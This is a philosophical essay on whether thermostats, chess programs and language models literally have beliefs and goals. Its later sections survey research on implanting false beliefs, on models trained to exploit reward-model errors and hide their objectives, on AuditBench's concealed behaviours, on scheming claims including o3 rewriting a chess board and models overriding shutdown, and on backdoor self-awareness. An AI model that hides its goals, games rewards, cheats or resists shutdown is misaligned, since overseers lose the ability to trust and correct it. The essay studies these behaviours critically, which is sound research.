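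Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Brown and Jones might have rival theories of what Ella believes that both predict her behaviour well but fail on different occasions. If neither theory does better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. On this view, which he calls "mild realism", some material reports about Ella, an ordinary person, would be neither plainly true nor plainly false.

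Dennett makes a good case that the patterns are real, but we can still ask why they are patterns of *belief*. A thermostat's behaviour over a winter also has a real pattern. "It turns on the heating whenever it thinks the room is too cold" is much shorter than a list of every time the heating came on. But "it turns on the heating below 19 degrees and turns it off above 21" is also much shorter than the list, and it doesn't mention beliefs.

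Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a further requirement, which he calls the *unity condition*. We should explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if this brings together episodes that would otherwise have little in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One simple mechanism explains every case, so we have no reason to say that the creature thinks food is nearby. Another animal might run, swim, climb or dig, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. These episodes are alike in that the animal does something likely to get it food, so we cannot describe the pattern without mentioning food.

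The thermostat fails this condition, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. McCarthy pointed out that different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, so a report of their beliefs does apply to machines that work differently. But "turns on the heating below the set temperature" applies to them too. A chess program meets the condition much better. It may stop a pawn from reaching the last row by capturing it, blocking it or threatening checkmate on the other side of the board. These moves look nothing alike, and we can see what they have in common only by considering what they achieve.

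### The thirsty lawn

Searle thinks none of this could make a report about a machine literally true. If Ann says she is thirsty, she reports a state that is about water however anyone else interprets it. Searle calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. If she says her lawn is thirsty, she means only that it needs water, and the lawn behaves *as if* it wanted some. The French sentence "J'ai soif" really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*.

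On this view, the symbols in a chess program stand for knights and bishops only because programmers and players use them that way, and the thermostat, like the lawn, only behaves as if it had mental states. Searle warns that if we took as-if reports literally, we would have to credit everything with a mind, because even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to get to the bottom.

Dennett answers that our own intentionality is derived too. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule for four hundred years. You build a robot to carry the capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Someone who agrees with Searle would say that the robot's goals are only derived from yours. But natural selection shaped people to preserve their genes, much as you designed the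 robot to preserve you. So if having derived goals means that the robot doesn't really want anything, then we don't really want anything either.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't have real wants just because somebody built it for a purpose. But it doesn't show that what we believe and want depends on natural selection. Bennett objects that people understood each other's beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of evolution.

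Dennett argues that we need evolution to say when an animal has made a mistake. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at windblown bits of bark. We could say that it mistakes the bark for a fly, or that it correctly sees something small and dark. For Dennett, it has made a mistake if natural selection preserved its ancestors' snapping because the snapping caught flies. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores bark the rest of the time, we can say that it wants flies and has made a mistake. Similarly, we can see that Malcolm's dog is wrong about the oak without a theory of evolution. The thermostat wired up backwards does nothing else that we could look at, so we had to ask what its owners wanted.

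### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour alone, however complicated, can't make a machine intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far, and prints the next line. The machine says as many clever things as a person would, but Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

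We can't use the intentional stance to distinguish this machine from a person at a keyboard. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains that taking the stance commits us to nothing about how a system works inside, except that it produces the right behaviour. Dennett described two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One copies her inner processes and the other runs a very different program, but he said her beliefs and desires would predict both robots' actions equally well. By the same reasoning, we could predict what Block's machine will type by asking what a sensible person would believe.

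Nobody could build the table. If the judge had a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would give 10^90 conversations, and there are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. (A language model uses far less storage, so it can't be a table of this kind.) Dennett says in *True Believers* that a system needs a complicated inner structure to behave flexibly and in varied ways, and in practice he is surely right. But Block's point is about what belief *is*. If belief were nothing more than predictable behaviour, the table would have beliefs, whether or not anyone could build it.

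Smaller tables of this kind exist. Chess programs can use them for endings with seven or fewer pieces, where other programs have already worked out the right move in every position. Suppose a program looks up a move that traps your king. You could predict the move well by assuming that the program wants to trap your king, but it has not considered where your king could go. The program is like the rat that presses a lever out of habit but looks just like one that wants a pellet.

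### Where to draw the line

These arguments suggest four ways to separate literal reports from figures of speech, and they give different results for the two machines.

| A report is literal only if | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| it predicts more than a simpler description would | No | Yes |
| the system has internal states that play the role of beliefs | Barely | Yes, about the game |
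| the system's history gives its states a function | Yes | Yes |
| the system is conscious | No | No |

Predictive gain excludes lecterns and thermostats, but it doesn't exclude Block's table. A useful prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a literal report.

A history that gives a state a function helps explain what counts as an error. Dennett describes a drinks machine that was made to accept American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin was a mistake in America, but it is what the machine's new owners want. Bennett objects that the machine doesn't *do* anything to get coins, so it has nothing like a want, and it makes no sense to say it believes anything about them. He seems to be right that a function isn't enough for belief. It may not be necessary either. If lightning struck a swamp and produced an exact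 copy of Ann, as Davidson once imagined happening to himself, the copy would have no history, but she would reach for an umbrella when it rained, and it would be odd to deny that she thought it was raining.

Requiring consciousness would rule out both machines, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that neither is conscious. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues in this direction. A man builds a robot to mine a medicine on a distant planet, then moves it to another planet, where by luck its detectors pick out a valuable solvent. The robot still talks about the medicine, so he fits two translation devices that change what it says and what it hears. According to Anderson, whether the robot now believes that it is mining the solvent depends on whether the devices are parts of it, and its behaviour and inner workings can't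 settle that. But if somebody kidnapped the man's neighbour and tricked her in the same way, so that she thought she was growing flowers while she was really mining, we would have no doubt that she was deceived. Anderson concludes that only a being whose interests matter morally can have beliefs.

This seems backwards. Tricking the neighbour is wrong partly because it gives her false beliefs, so she must be able to have beliefs before we can wrong her in this way. The robot may well believe something even if it is unclear what, just as a dog may believe that something went up a tree without having our concept of a cat. Searle has a more direct argument for consciousness, but it relies on his connection principle, which does not easily explain how Ruth's unconscious resentment makes her late.

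That leaves internal states that play the role of beliefs, which is also how we separated Malcolm's dog from the plover. The thermostat has a state that carries information about the room, but the state's only use is to control the heating. Dennett adds that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. The state concerns Ann's bedroom because somebody put the thermostat there. We can therefore replace "Ann's bedroom" with any other description of the room, but "It thinks the room is too cold" is still a figure of speech, though a harmless one.

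A chess program that searches for its moves keeps a record of where the pieces are, updates it after each move, and uses it to compare very different plans. If we changed its goal from winning to losing, the same record would help it lose. So "it thinks its queen is protected" can be literally true, even though the program has no information about queens outside chess. Some useful reports of this kind are less literal. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in that program represented such a rule. This describes how the program tends to play, rather like Curry's report that his cats believe it is dinner time. It doesn't identify a state that the program uses to choose its moves.

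Saying that a chess program "wants to win" is somewhat less literal than saying that it "thinks its queen is protected". The program gives up its queen if that leads to checkmate, so it treats keeping the queen only as a means to winning. But somebody else chose checkmate as its goal, and nothing that happens during a game could change that goal.

Neither machine can avow anything. A programmer could make the chess program print "I believe I am winning" whenever its score passed a certain number. The sentence might be reliable, because the score depends on the position on the board, much as Ann's answer depends on the weather. But George, who answers by a similar rule, understands the word "believe" and can see why the rule works. The program does neither, and it would play the same way if the programmer replaced "I believe" with unrelated words.

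## What a language model believes

A language model can print "I believe that" without a programmer having written the sentence for it. If you ask one whether it thinks the earth is flat, it will say no, give reasons, and rephrase them if you didn't follow. With Malcolm's dog, we had only behaviour to go on. A language model produces avowals on request, and we have to ask whether it has any beliefs for them to express.

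Seymour never mentions machines in *Two Concepts of Belief*, so applying his distinction to them goes beyond what he wrote. In his clearest case of an intentional report, a person asserts a sentence and the reporter concludes that she believes it, assuming she is sincere, reflexive and semantically competent. Language models do well on competence, at least if that means being able to paraphrase one's words. Sincerity is harder to judge, because an insincere speaker believes one thing and asserts another. We can't tell whether a model is sincere until we know whether it believes anything.

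Seymour's argument that authority over a belief requires language doesn't help, because it doesn't follow that everything with language has authority. His earlier view, that intentional beliefs are dispositions to assent, would make the question too easy, since a chatbot may agree with Ann that her poem is excellent and agree with Jay, in another conversation, that the same poem is dreadful. It is better to begin with the material report and ask whether a model believes anything, whatever it prints about itself.

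### One network, many conversations

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers then combine and change these lists, and the numbers that come out of each layer are the network's *activations*. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute how likely each possible token is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

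The weights come from training rather than being set by hand. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain training with an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which scores a bank's customers for creditworthiness. The designers compare SmartCredit's score for a customer with a human assessor's score, and the program changes its weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with millions of old cases. A language model gets its weights in much the same way, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of texts, and is then trained further in how to answer people. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations depend on the text.

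In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage us to see language models as more human than they are. He recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how they work. When Ann asks who first walked on the moon, the network computes which tokens are likely to follow her question. This reminder is useful, but it describes only the network's task. To do the task well, the network may need states that carry information about the moon landing, and some of those states might be beliefs.

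When we say that a language model believes something, we also have to decide what "the model" refers to. It could be the network with its weights, the running instance computing the replies in one conversation, or the character whose words the network produces, such as a helpful assistant.

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot to play an ancient astronomer, and it tells her that the sun goes round the earth. It tells Jay, who is doing his homework, that the earth goes round the sun. If the network behind the chatbot believed everything it printed, it would believe both. It seems better to say that Ann's astronomer believes the sun goes round the earth in the same sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. The report of the astronomer's belief is true in the story, and nothing outside the story needs to have that belief.

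In a 2023 paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, Shanahan suggested that we treat a chatbot's ordinary replies as role play too, with the helpful assistant as one more character. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot announces that it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits its answers, but if we run the last step again, it may name a different one. In that case "It's thinking of a teapot" was never true, however well the chatbot played. (A model that writes hidden notes before it answers could settle on an object at the start.)

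Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the other options he considers, which are the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and "virtual instances" of the model that may be spread over several machines. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company can compute one reply in one building and the next in another, and the same chips serve many customers. The model itself isn't much better if we mean the mathematical function. Cappelen and Dever point out that an abstract structure has no location and never began to exist, so it is hard to see how it could find anything out.

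Beliefs that come from a conversation fit Chalmers's view well. If Ann mentions that her train leaves at noon, the chatbot can later use this to suggest an early lunch. The weights haven't changed, and the information isn't available in Jay's conversation. So if anything believes that Ann's train leaves at noon, it is the participant in her conversation. The information that Paris is in France is in the weights, so it is available in every conversation. Since the participant in Ann's conversation can use both kinds of information, it is the best candidate for the believer. "The model believes that Paris is in France" is then short for saying that the participant in nearly any conversation would believe it.

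### A signal for "true"

We separated literal reports about dogs and chess programs from figures of speech by looking for an internal state that does the work of a belief. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for finding such a state in a language model:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model has had good evidence, the state should mostly mark true statements as true and false ones as false.
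- **Coherence:** if the state marks "Lima is in Peru" as true, it should mark "Lima is not in Peru" as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same state should mark truth on different subjects, such as cities and chemistry.
- **Use:** the state should affect what the model prints.

The accuracy condition allows for false beliefs. It requires only that the state be right often enough to give us reason to connect it with truth rather than with, say, politeness. Use matters for the same reason it did with rats, since a rat can press a lever without using all the information it has about the lever. Uniformity is less obviously a condition on belief. Nobody has shown that a dog's brain marks truth in the same way for cats and for food, and it would be odd to withdraw our reports of what dogs believe if it didn't. But researchers need some uniformity to read a model's beliefs on many subjects with a single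 instrument.

The usual instrument is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They give the network statements that they know to be true or false, and record the activations at one layer when it reaches the end of each statement. If we call this list of numbers h, the probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from its own list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true:

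p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements. If it still separates true from false, the activations carry information about truth, or at least about something that correlates with it.

The first probes often picked up something other than truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a classifier of this general kind could often tell true statements from false ones, even on subjects outside its training set. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on statements containing "not", and it did badly. The probe may have been detecting familiar word pairs. "Paris" occurs with "France" more often than with "Peru", so a probe that detected such pairs could do well on simple statements but would classify "Paris is not the capital of France"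 as true.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labelled examples. Their method searches the activations for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as probabilities of truth should. But other signals can have this property. For example, if a text mentions someone's opinion, the probabilities that this person would agree with a statement and with its negation may also add up to one. So this property alone doesn't show that a signal is related to what the model believes.

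Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023, and got networks to treat false statements as true and vice versa. This is better evidence of belief than any number of correct classifications by a probe, because it shows that the state the probe detects affects what the network does.

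### Baking a cake at 450°F

When a model gives the right answer, it is hard to know whether it believes the answer or is only repeating a common sentence. Researchers can test this by giving a model a false belief and seeing how far the effects spread. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, using Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments. Some claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to a rival league in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

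They compared three methods. The simplest was to put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts written by another model. The second was to edit the weights directly to change what the model associates with a subject. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the claim were true. For each claim they used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

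One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment (a hotter oven wears out sooner). Models with the claim in their prompt and models trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with it, except when the claim was absurd. Editing the weights worked poorly, since it might change one answer without changing others that should change with it.

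Several tests then challenged the models' answers. In one, a prompt said that their training had included something false and told them to answer according to what they actually believed. The models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. The trained models also kept the claim when a second model argued against them for four turns, and some tried to persuade the second model. Giving them more time to think made little difference. In one transcript, a model considers both temperatures, notes that 350°F is common advice, and still settles on 450°F.

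Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the corresponding fact as false, both for the trained models and for the ones that had the claim in their prompt. If we relied on the probes, we would credit the prompted models with beliefs that they often drop when somebody challenges them. Perhaps the probes detect only what the model is treating as true for the moment, as Ann might while she reads a novel.

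In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and trained probes specifically to tell false claims from true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that a probe catches. For example, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been responding to traces of that.

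The result was stranger for the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. The model resembles Seymour's woman, who says that whales are mammals but denies it whenever she sees one. However, she is misled by how whales look, while the model's two tasks involved the same law. "It believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" seems neither plainly true nor plainly false of this model. It would be more accurate to say that the model uses the false law in calculations.

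### New York, capital of Canada

Training a new model for every false claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between two markers in its prompt. Their training documents were like those in the earlier study, but each began with the relevant claim between the markers. They then tested the model on claims that had not been in its training, such as that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believes this should give a high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

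A response counted as showing belief only if it relied on the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, did this 9% of the time on simple questions. It often went along with a claim but nearly always added that the claim came from the prompt. After training with 100 claims, the rate was 65%, and with 10,000 claims it was 86%. But when a user objected twice and said that reliable sources disagreed, the trained model backed down more often than models trained on a single claim.

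Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model privately classified the claims as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely later on. When the original model processed a false claim, words like "false" and "wrong" showed up strongly, but in the trained model they showed up no more than for true claims. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the claims. However, the researchers use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes", and they say that behaviour alone can't prove more. In a further experiment they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they point out that it may then have learned to hide the source of a claim without believing the claim any more than before.

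If this model believes that New York is the capital of Canada, that is another reason not to identify the believer with the network. With the training settings the researchers chose, the model acted on a false claim more often only when the prompt contained that claim. The same weights could therefore produce one conversation in which Canada's capital is in the Himalayas and another in which it is Ottawa.

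### Are these beliefs?

A model trained on the documents about cakes meets most of the standard that Starzak and Newen set for animals. It has a state that carries the information (or misinformation) that cakes bake at 450°F. This state affects recipes, computer code and budgets, so it isn't tied to one response, and the model combines it with other information.

They also require that an animal be able to revise a belief when it gets new evidence, and the experiments are harder to interpret on this point. Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign that a belief is deep. Yet Malcolm's dog seemed to have a real belief partly because it would leave the oak when it heard the cat in the maple. A model that would stick to 450°F whatever happened would have something more like a fixed idea. However, the model had been trained on thousands of documents supporting the claim, and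 a few turns of argument are weak evidence by comparison. Ann wouldn't stop believing that Paris is in France just because a stranger argued with her either. We would learn more by testing whether the model gives up the claim after a long series of cakes burnt at 450°F.

So we have fairly good reason to say literally that the model believes cakes should bake at 450°F. If Ann bakes her pizzas at 450°F, we can also report materially that the model believes cakes should bake at the temperature Ann uses for pizza, though it has no information about her. We don't have the same reason to say literally that the chatbot believes the sun moves when it plays an astronomer, because it stops relying on that claim as soon as Ann asks it to drop the role.

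A sceptic could say that a network that has never seen a cake can't have beliefs about cakes. This is the *symbol grounding* problem, one of the objections the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein answer in defending the view that we should take mental states in language models seriously. One reply is that we know Galileo only from texts but still have beliefs about him. The sceptic can answer that we have seen other people, whereas the network has seen nothing. Cappelen and Dever reply differently, holding that what a system's outputs are about depends on its connections with the outside world, including its history. On their view, SmartCredit's "550" is about Lucie's creditworthiness partly because its training used assessments of real people. By the same reasoning, a network's word "cake" could be about cakes because its training texts came from people who baked and ate them.

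### How much to claim

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some artificial systems have beliefs under existing theories of belief. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines a belief by how it disposes someone to act, given their desires and other beliefs. His definition is close to our repaired version of Seymour's test, but it doesn't require the belief to arise from evidence.

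Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a *language agent*, a program that gives a language model a memory and lets it make and revise plans. Twenty-five such agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, which they perceive only through descriptions in English. Each agent's program keeps a file of what the agent has observed, picks out the relevant entries, and prompts the language model for a plan. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that an agent believes something if a sentence to that effect is in its memory file, because the program gives the sentence the right influence on what the agent does. A sentence in a file that nothing ever read would not be a belief, because it would have no such influence.

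This argument supports the material report. It doesn't require the agent to know what it believes, although the agent could presumably consult its file. On most of the theories they discuss, it doesn't require consciousness either. Eric Schwitzgebel is an exception, since he counts tendencies to have conscious experiences as part of believing, but even on his view an agent that isn't conscious could be a borderline case of a believer. The argument applies most clearly to agents, because a language model by itself doesn't keep memories or carry out long plans. Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on whether language models represent the world internally, and find the evidence about the models' dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive.

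The two philosophers who invented SmartCredit defend the strongest view in later work, arguing that models such as ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observable fact that ChatGPT answers questions. Whoever answers a question correctly, in the ordinary way, knows the answer, and whoever knows something believes it. The weak point is the word "answers". Block's enormous table of conversations also answers questions in one sense, but it doesn't know anything. If "answering" requires more than printing a suitable reply, we have to check whether ChatGPT does it, which again means looking for states that function as beliefs.

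The two philosophers also think that long conversations with a language model support the impression that it has a mind, whereas that impression soon wore off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that even a model that stayed consistent might only be better at producing a false impression. They compare seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud.

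Full attribution isn't quite what Seymour means by an intentional report, because ChatGPT could literally believe that the earth is round without having any special standing to say what it believes. But if it also sincerely *asserts* things, including about its own beliefs, Seymour's rule for inferring intentional belief from assertion might apply to it. So this view comes closest to claiming that language models have full intentionality.

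Chalmers makes a weaker claim, that the things we talk to are quasi-agents with *quasi-beliefs* and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he leaves open whether it is also a real belief. This lets researchers predict that a model will recommend 450°F without first agreeing on a theory of mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that we eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. We do if we want to know whether a material report is literally correct. "The model quasi-believes that cakes bake at 450°F" is weaker than a material report, and Block's table would presumably have quasi-beliefs too.

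Shanahan is even more cautious, as are Freire and colleagues, who allow as-if descriptions of what a system can do but think we have to ask separately, for each capacity, whether a stronger description is justified. Searle would go further and compare all such talk to calling a lawn thirsty. The warning about faces in clouds is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's charming remarks about itself, but it is a weaker objection to the cake experiments, where the evidence included computer code and maintenance budgets.

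We learn much less about avowals from those experiments. When a prompt told the trained models to say what they actually believed, they mostly gave the implanted answer, so they reported their beliefs about cakes correctly even though those beliefs were false. They could have used George's method, answering the question about belief by answering the question about cakes. If so, the answer would change along with the belief. But George also understands why he may add "I believe", whereas a model could learn to add the words simply because people do.

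## What a language model aims at, and whether it can tell us

If you ask a chatbot what it wants, it will probably say that it wants to help. In the cake experiments, we could check a model's answers against a belief that researchers had implanted, but we usually have no such check on what a chatbot says about its goals.

We can safely assume that Fido wants food and wants to avoid danger, and work out from his behaviour what he believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can't assume anything like this about a language model. We are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, as we were with the thermostat that was wired backwards. Fido also does things besides bark. If all a model does is print text, and it prints one claim and later the opposite, it may never do anything that shows which claim it believes.

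Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training a goal into a model themselves, then seeing what the model does and what it says about itself.

### Chocolate in the recipes

Companies often train chatbots using a *reward model*, a second network that scores possible answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing such mistakes, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about.

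The model's behaviour is hard to dismiss as a habit because, unlike a rat that presses a lever out of habit, the model did things that had never earned it a reward. The simplest explanation is that it combined information about what reward models score highly with a general tendency to pursue high scores. We could test this further by adapting the rat experiments and convincing the model that reward models now penalise chocolate. It should then leave chocolate out if it aims at high scores, but carry on if adding it is only a habit.

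The model's answers did not reveal its objective when people asked about it. Marks and colleagues therefore set up what *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes as a blind auditing game, in which four teams tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded by searching the training data, analysing the model's activations and trying unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

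"The model aims at high scores from reward models" is a material report. If it is true, it is true because of a state that shapes the model's recipes and much else it does, and the model's silence about its objective doesn't count against the report. The report also stays true if we describe the reward model differently. If the reward model runs on the oldest computer in the building, then the model is trying to get high scores from a program on the oldest computer in the building, even though it has no information about the computer. But if each trick came from a separate habit and nothing connected the habits, the report would be only a figure of speech.

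In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 such models, each trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing PRISM-4 as behaving that way.

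At first the models often confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted harder cases, so they collected prompts that had produced confessions, had another model remove the revealing parts of the answers, and trained the models on the edited answers. The models then rarely confessed, but they all still showed the behaviour more than the original model did.

An investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58.0% when the investigator also had a tool that ran the model on many pieces of text without the usual chat format, so the model continued a document instead of answering as an assistant. Marks and colleagues introduced a related technique that gets the model to write the *user's* next message, where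 it may reveal what it has learned not to say in its own replies.

Not all of the 14 behaviours are goals. A model might flatter people without aiming at anything, much as some people say "um" a lot. Secret loyalty to a country is more plausibly a goal, because loyalty involves doing different things in different situations for the sake of the same country.

A model that denies its goal could resemble Ruth, who couldn't avow her resentment, or an ordinary liar, who has authority over what she wants but conceals it. The denials don't help us decide between these, because Ruth and the liar would both say "no". The models' early confessions fit lying better than repression, since the second round of training may only have taught them not to tell.

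Confessions can also be misleading. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model it has a goal and ask it to be honest about that goal. Its instructions to the program judging the answers include a warning that a model with no implanted behaviour will still invent a goal. Invented goals tend to be vague and vary between answers, whereas a model with a real hidden behaviour usually names the same specific thing each time. Asking many times is therefore more informative than asking the model to be honest.

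### Washoe and the swan

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people concluded that she was putting words together to make new meanings. A decade later the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, instead of writing down only the impressive examples. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

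In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI *scheming* is making similar mistakes. A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want it to have. Summerfield and colleagues say many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't make clear what would count as scheming, and describe results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support.

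They describe a well-known anecdote in which GPT-4 supposedly decided to hire a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out computers, and lied to him about being a machine. In fact a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website, because the model couldn't. They also discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and they accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model that makes an odd move may just be bad at chess.

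Their best example compares resisting shutdown to recommending a dessert. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to solve maths problems and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes overrides the shutdown command. Suppose another model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that a different one is better, and sometimes recommends that instead. Both models waver between two conflicting considerations, and although the first case sounds sinister, nobody would say that the model in the second was plotting. We need to know whether a model would avoid being shut down when nothing in the prompt favours doing so.

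Summerfield and colleagues object when people say, for example, that a model is "willing" to do harm, based on a story in which it plays a part. They compare the model to an actor who convincingly plays a gangster. His performance doesn't show that he wants to hurt anybody, and it doesn't predict what he will do after the show. Summerfield and colleagues don't object to all mental language, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

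The best reply is to accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. If a model plays characters, we should describe those characters in mental terms, because that is how we understand characters. The network may not want anything, but people who use a chatbot mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so what the assistant wants matters a great deal. This fits the view that the believer is the participant in a conversation. Deception also seems hard to study without mental terms, since Summerfield and colleagues say that a deceiver must privately represent how things really are.

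I think the reply is right about the language, but control conditions are still needed. I would add that a model's role-play can have real effects. An actor playing a poisoner uses coloured water, but a model playing a ruthless employee may have access to a real email account and send real emails. Role-play is therefore a poor excuse for what the model does, though it may still be a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from it later.

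A report of a model's goal is clearer if it specifies which conversations it covers. Suppose someone prompts a model to make public transport more efficient at all costs, and the model tries one method after another. We can say literally that the participant in that conversation is trying to make public transport more efficient. It doesn't matter that the goal came from the prompt, since people get many of their goals from their bosses. But "this model will do anything to get its way" is a claim about other conversations too, and one conversation isn't enough evidence for it.

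In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) suggests a similar standard, that a system is an agent to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour in many environments to achieve coherent goals. He notes that language models sometimes adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people determine the goals. The term suits a chess program well, but it would be less suitable for a model that accidentally learned to exploit its reward model's mistakes, because nobody would have chosen that goal.

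### Do you prefer risk or safety?

Suppose a model has a goal and tells us so. Its statement may be accurate even if the goal didn't cause it. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is accurate whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but the room's temperature doesn't cause the reading. Even an accurate statement that the goal did cause may lack first-person authority, as Ruth's statement about her resentment does, and an intentional report of the model's goal requires that authority.

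Models can be surprisingly accurate about how they have learned to behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, such as taking the riskier option in a series of choices. Ward reports that the models could then describe what they had learned, and that some could tell whether they had a *backdoor* (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger) even when the trigger was absent.

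Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with models that anyone can download. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write insecure computer code. Other models learned a game in which they had to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves or revealing what they were doing. The researchers then asked the models questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", or asked for a dictionary definition of the word the model had to get the user to say.

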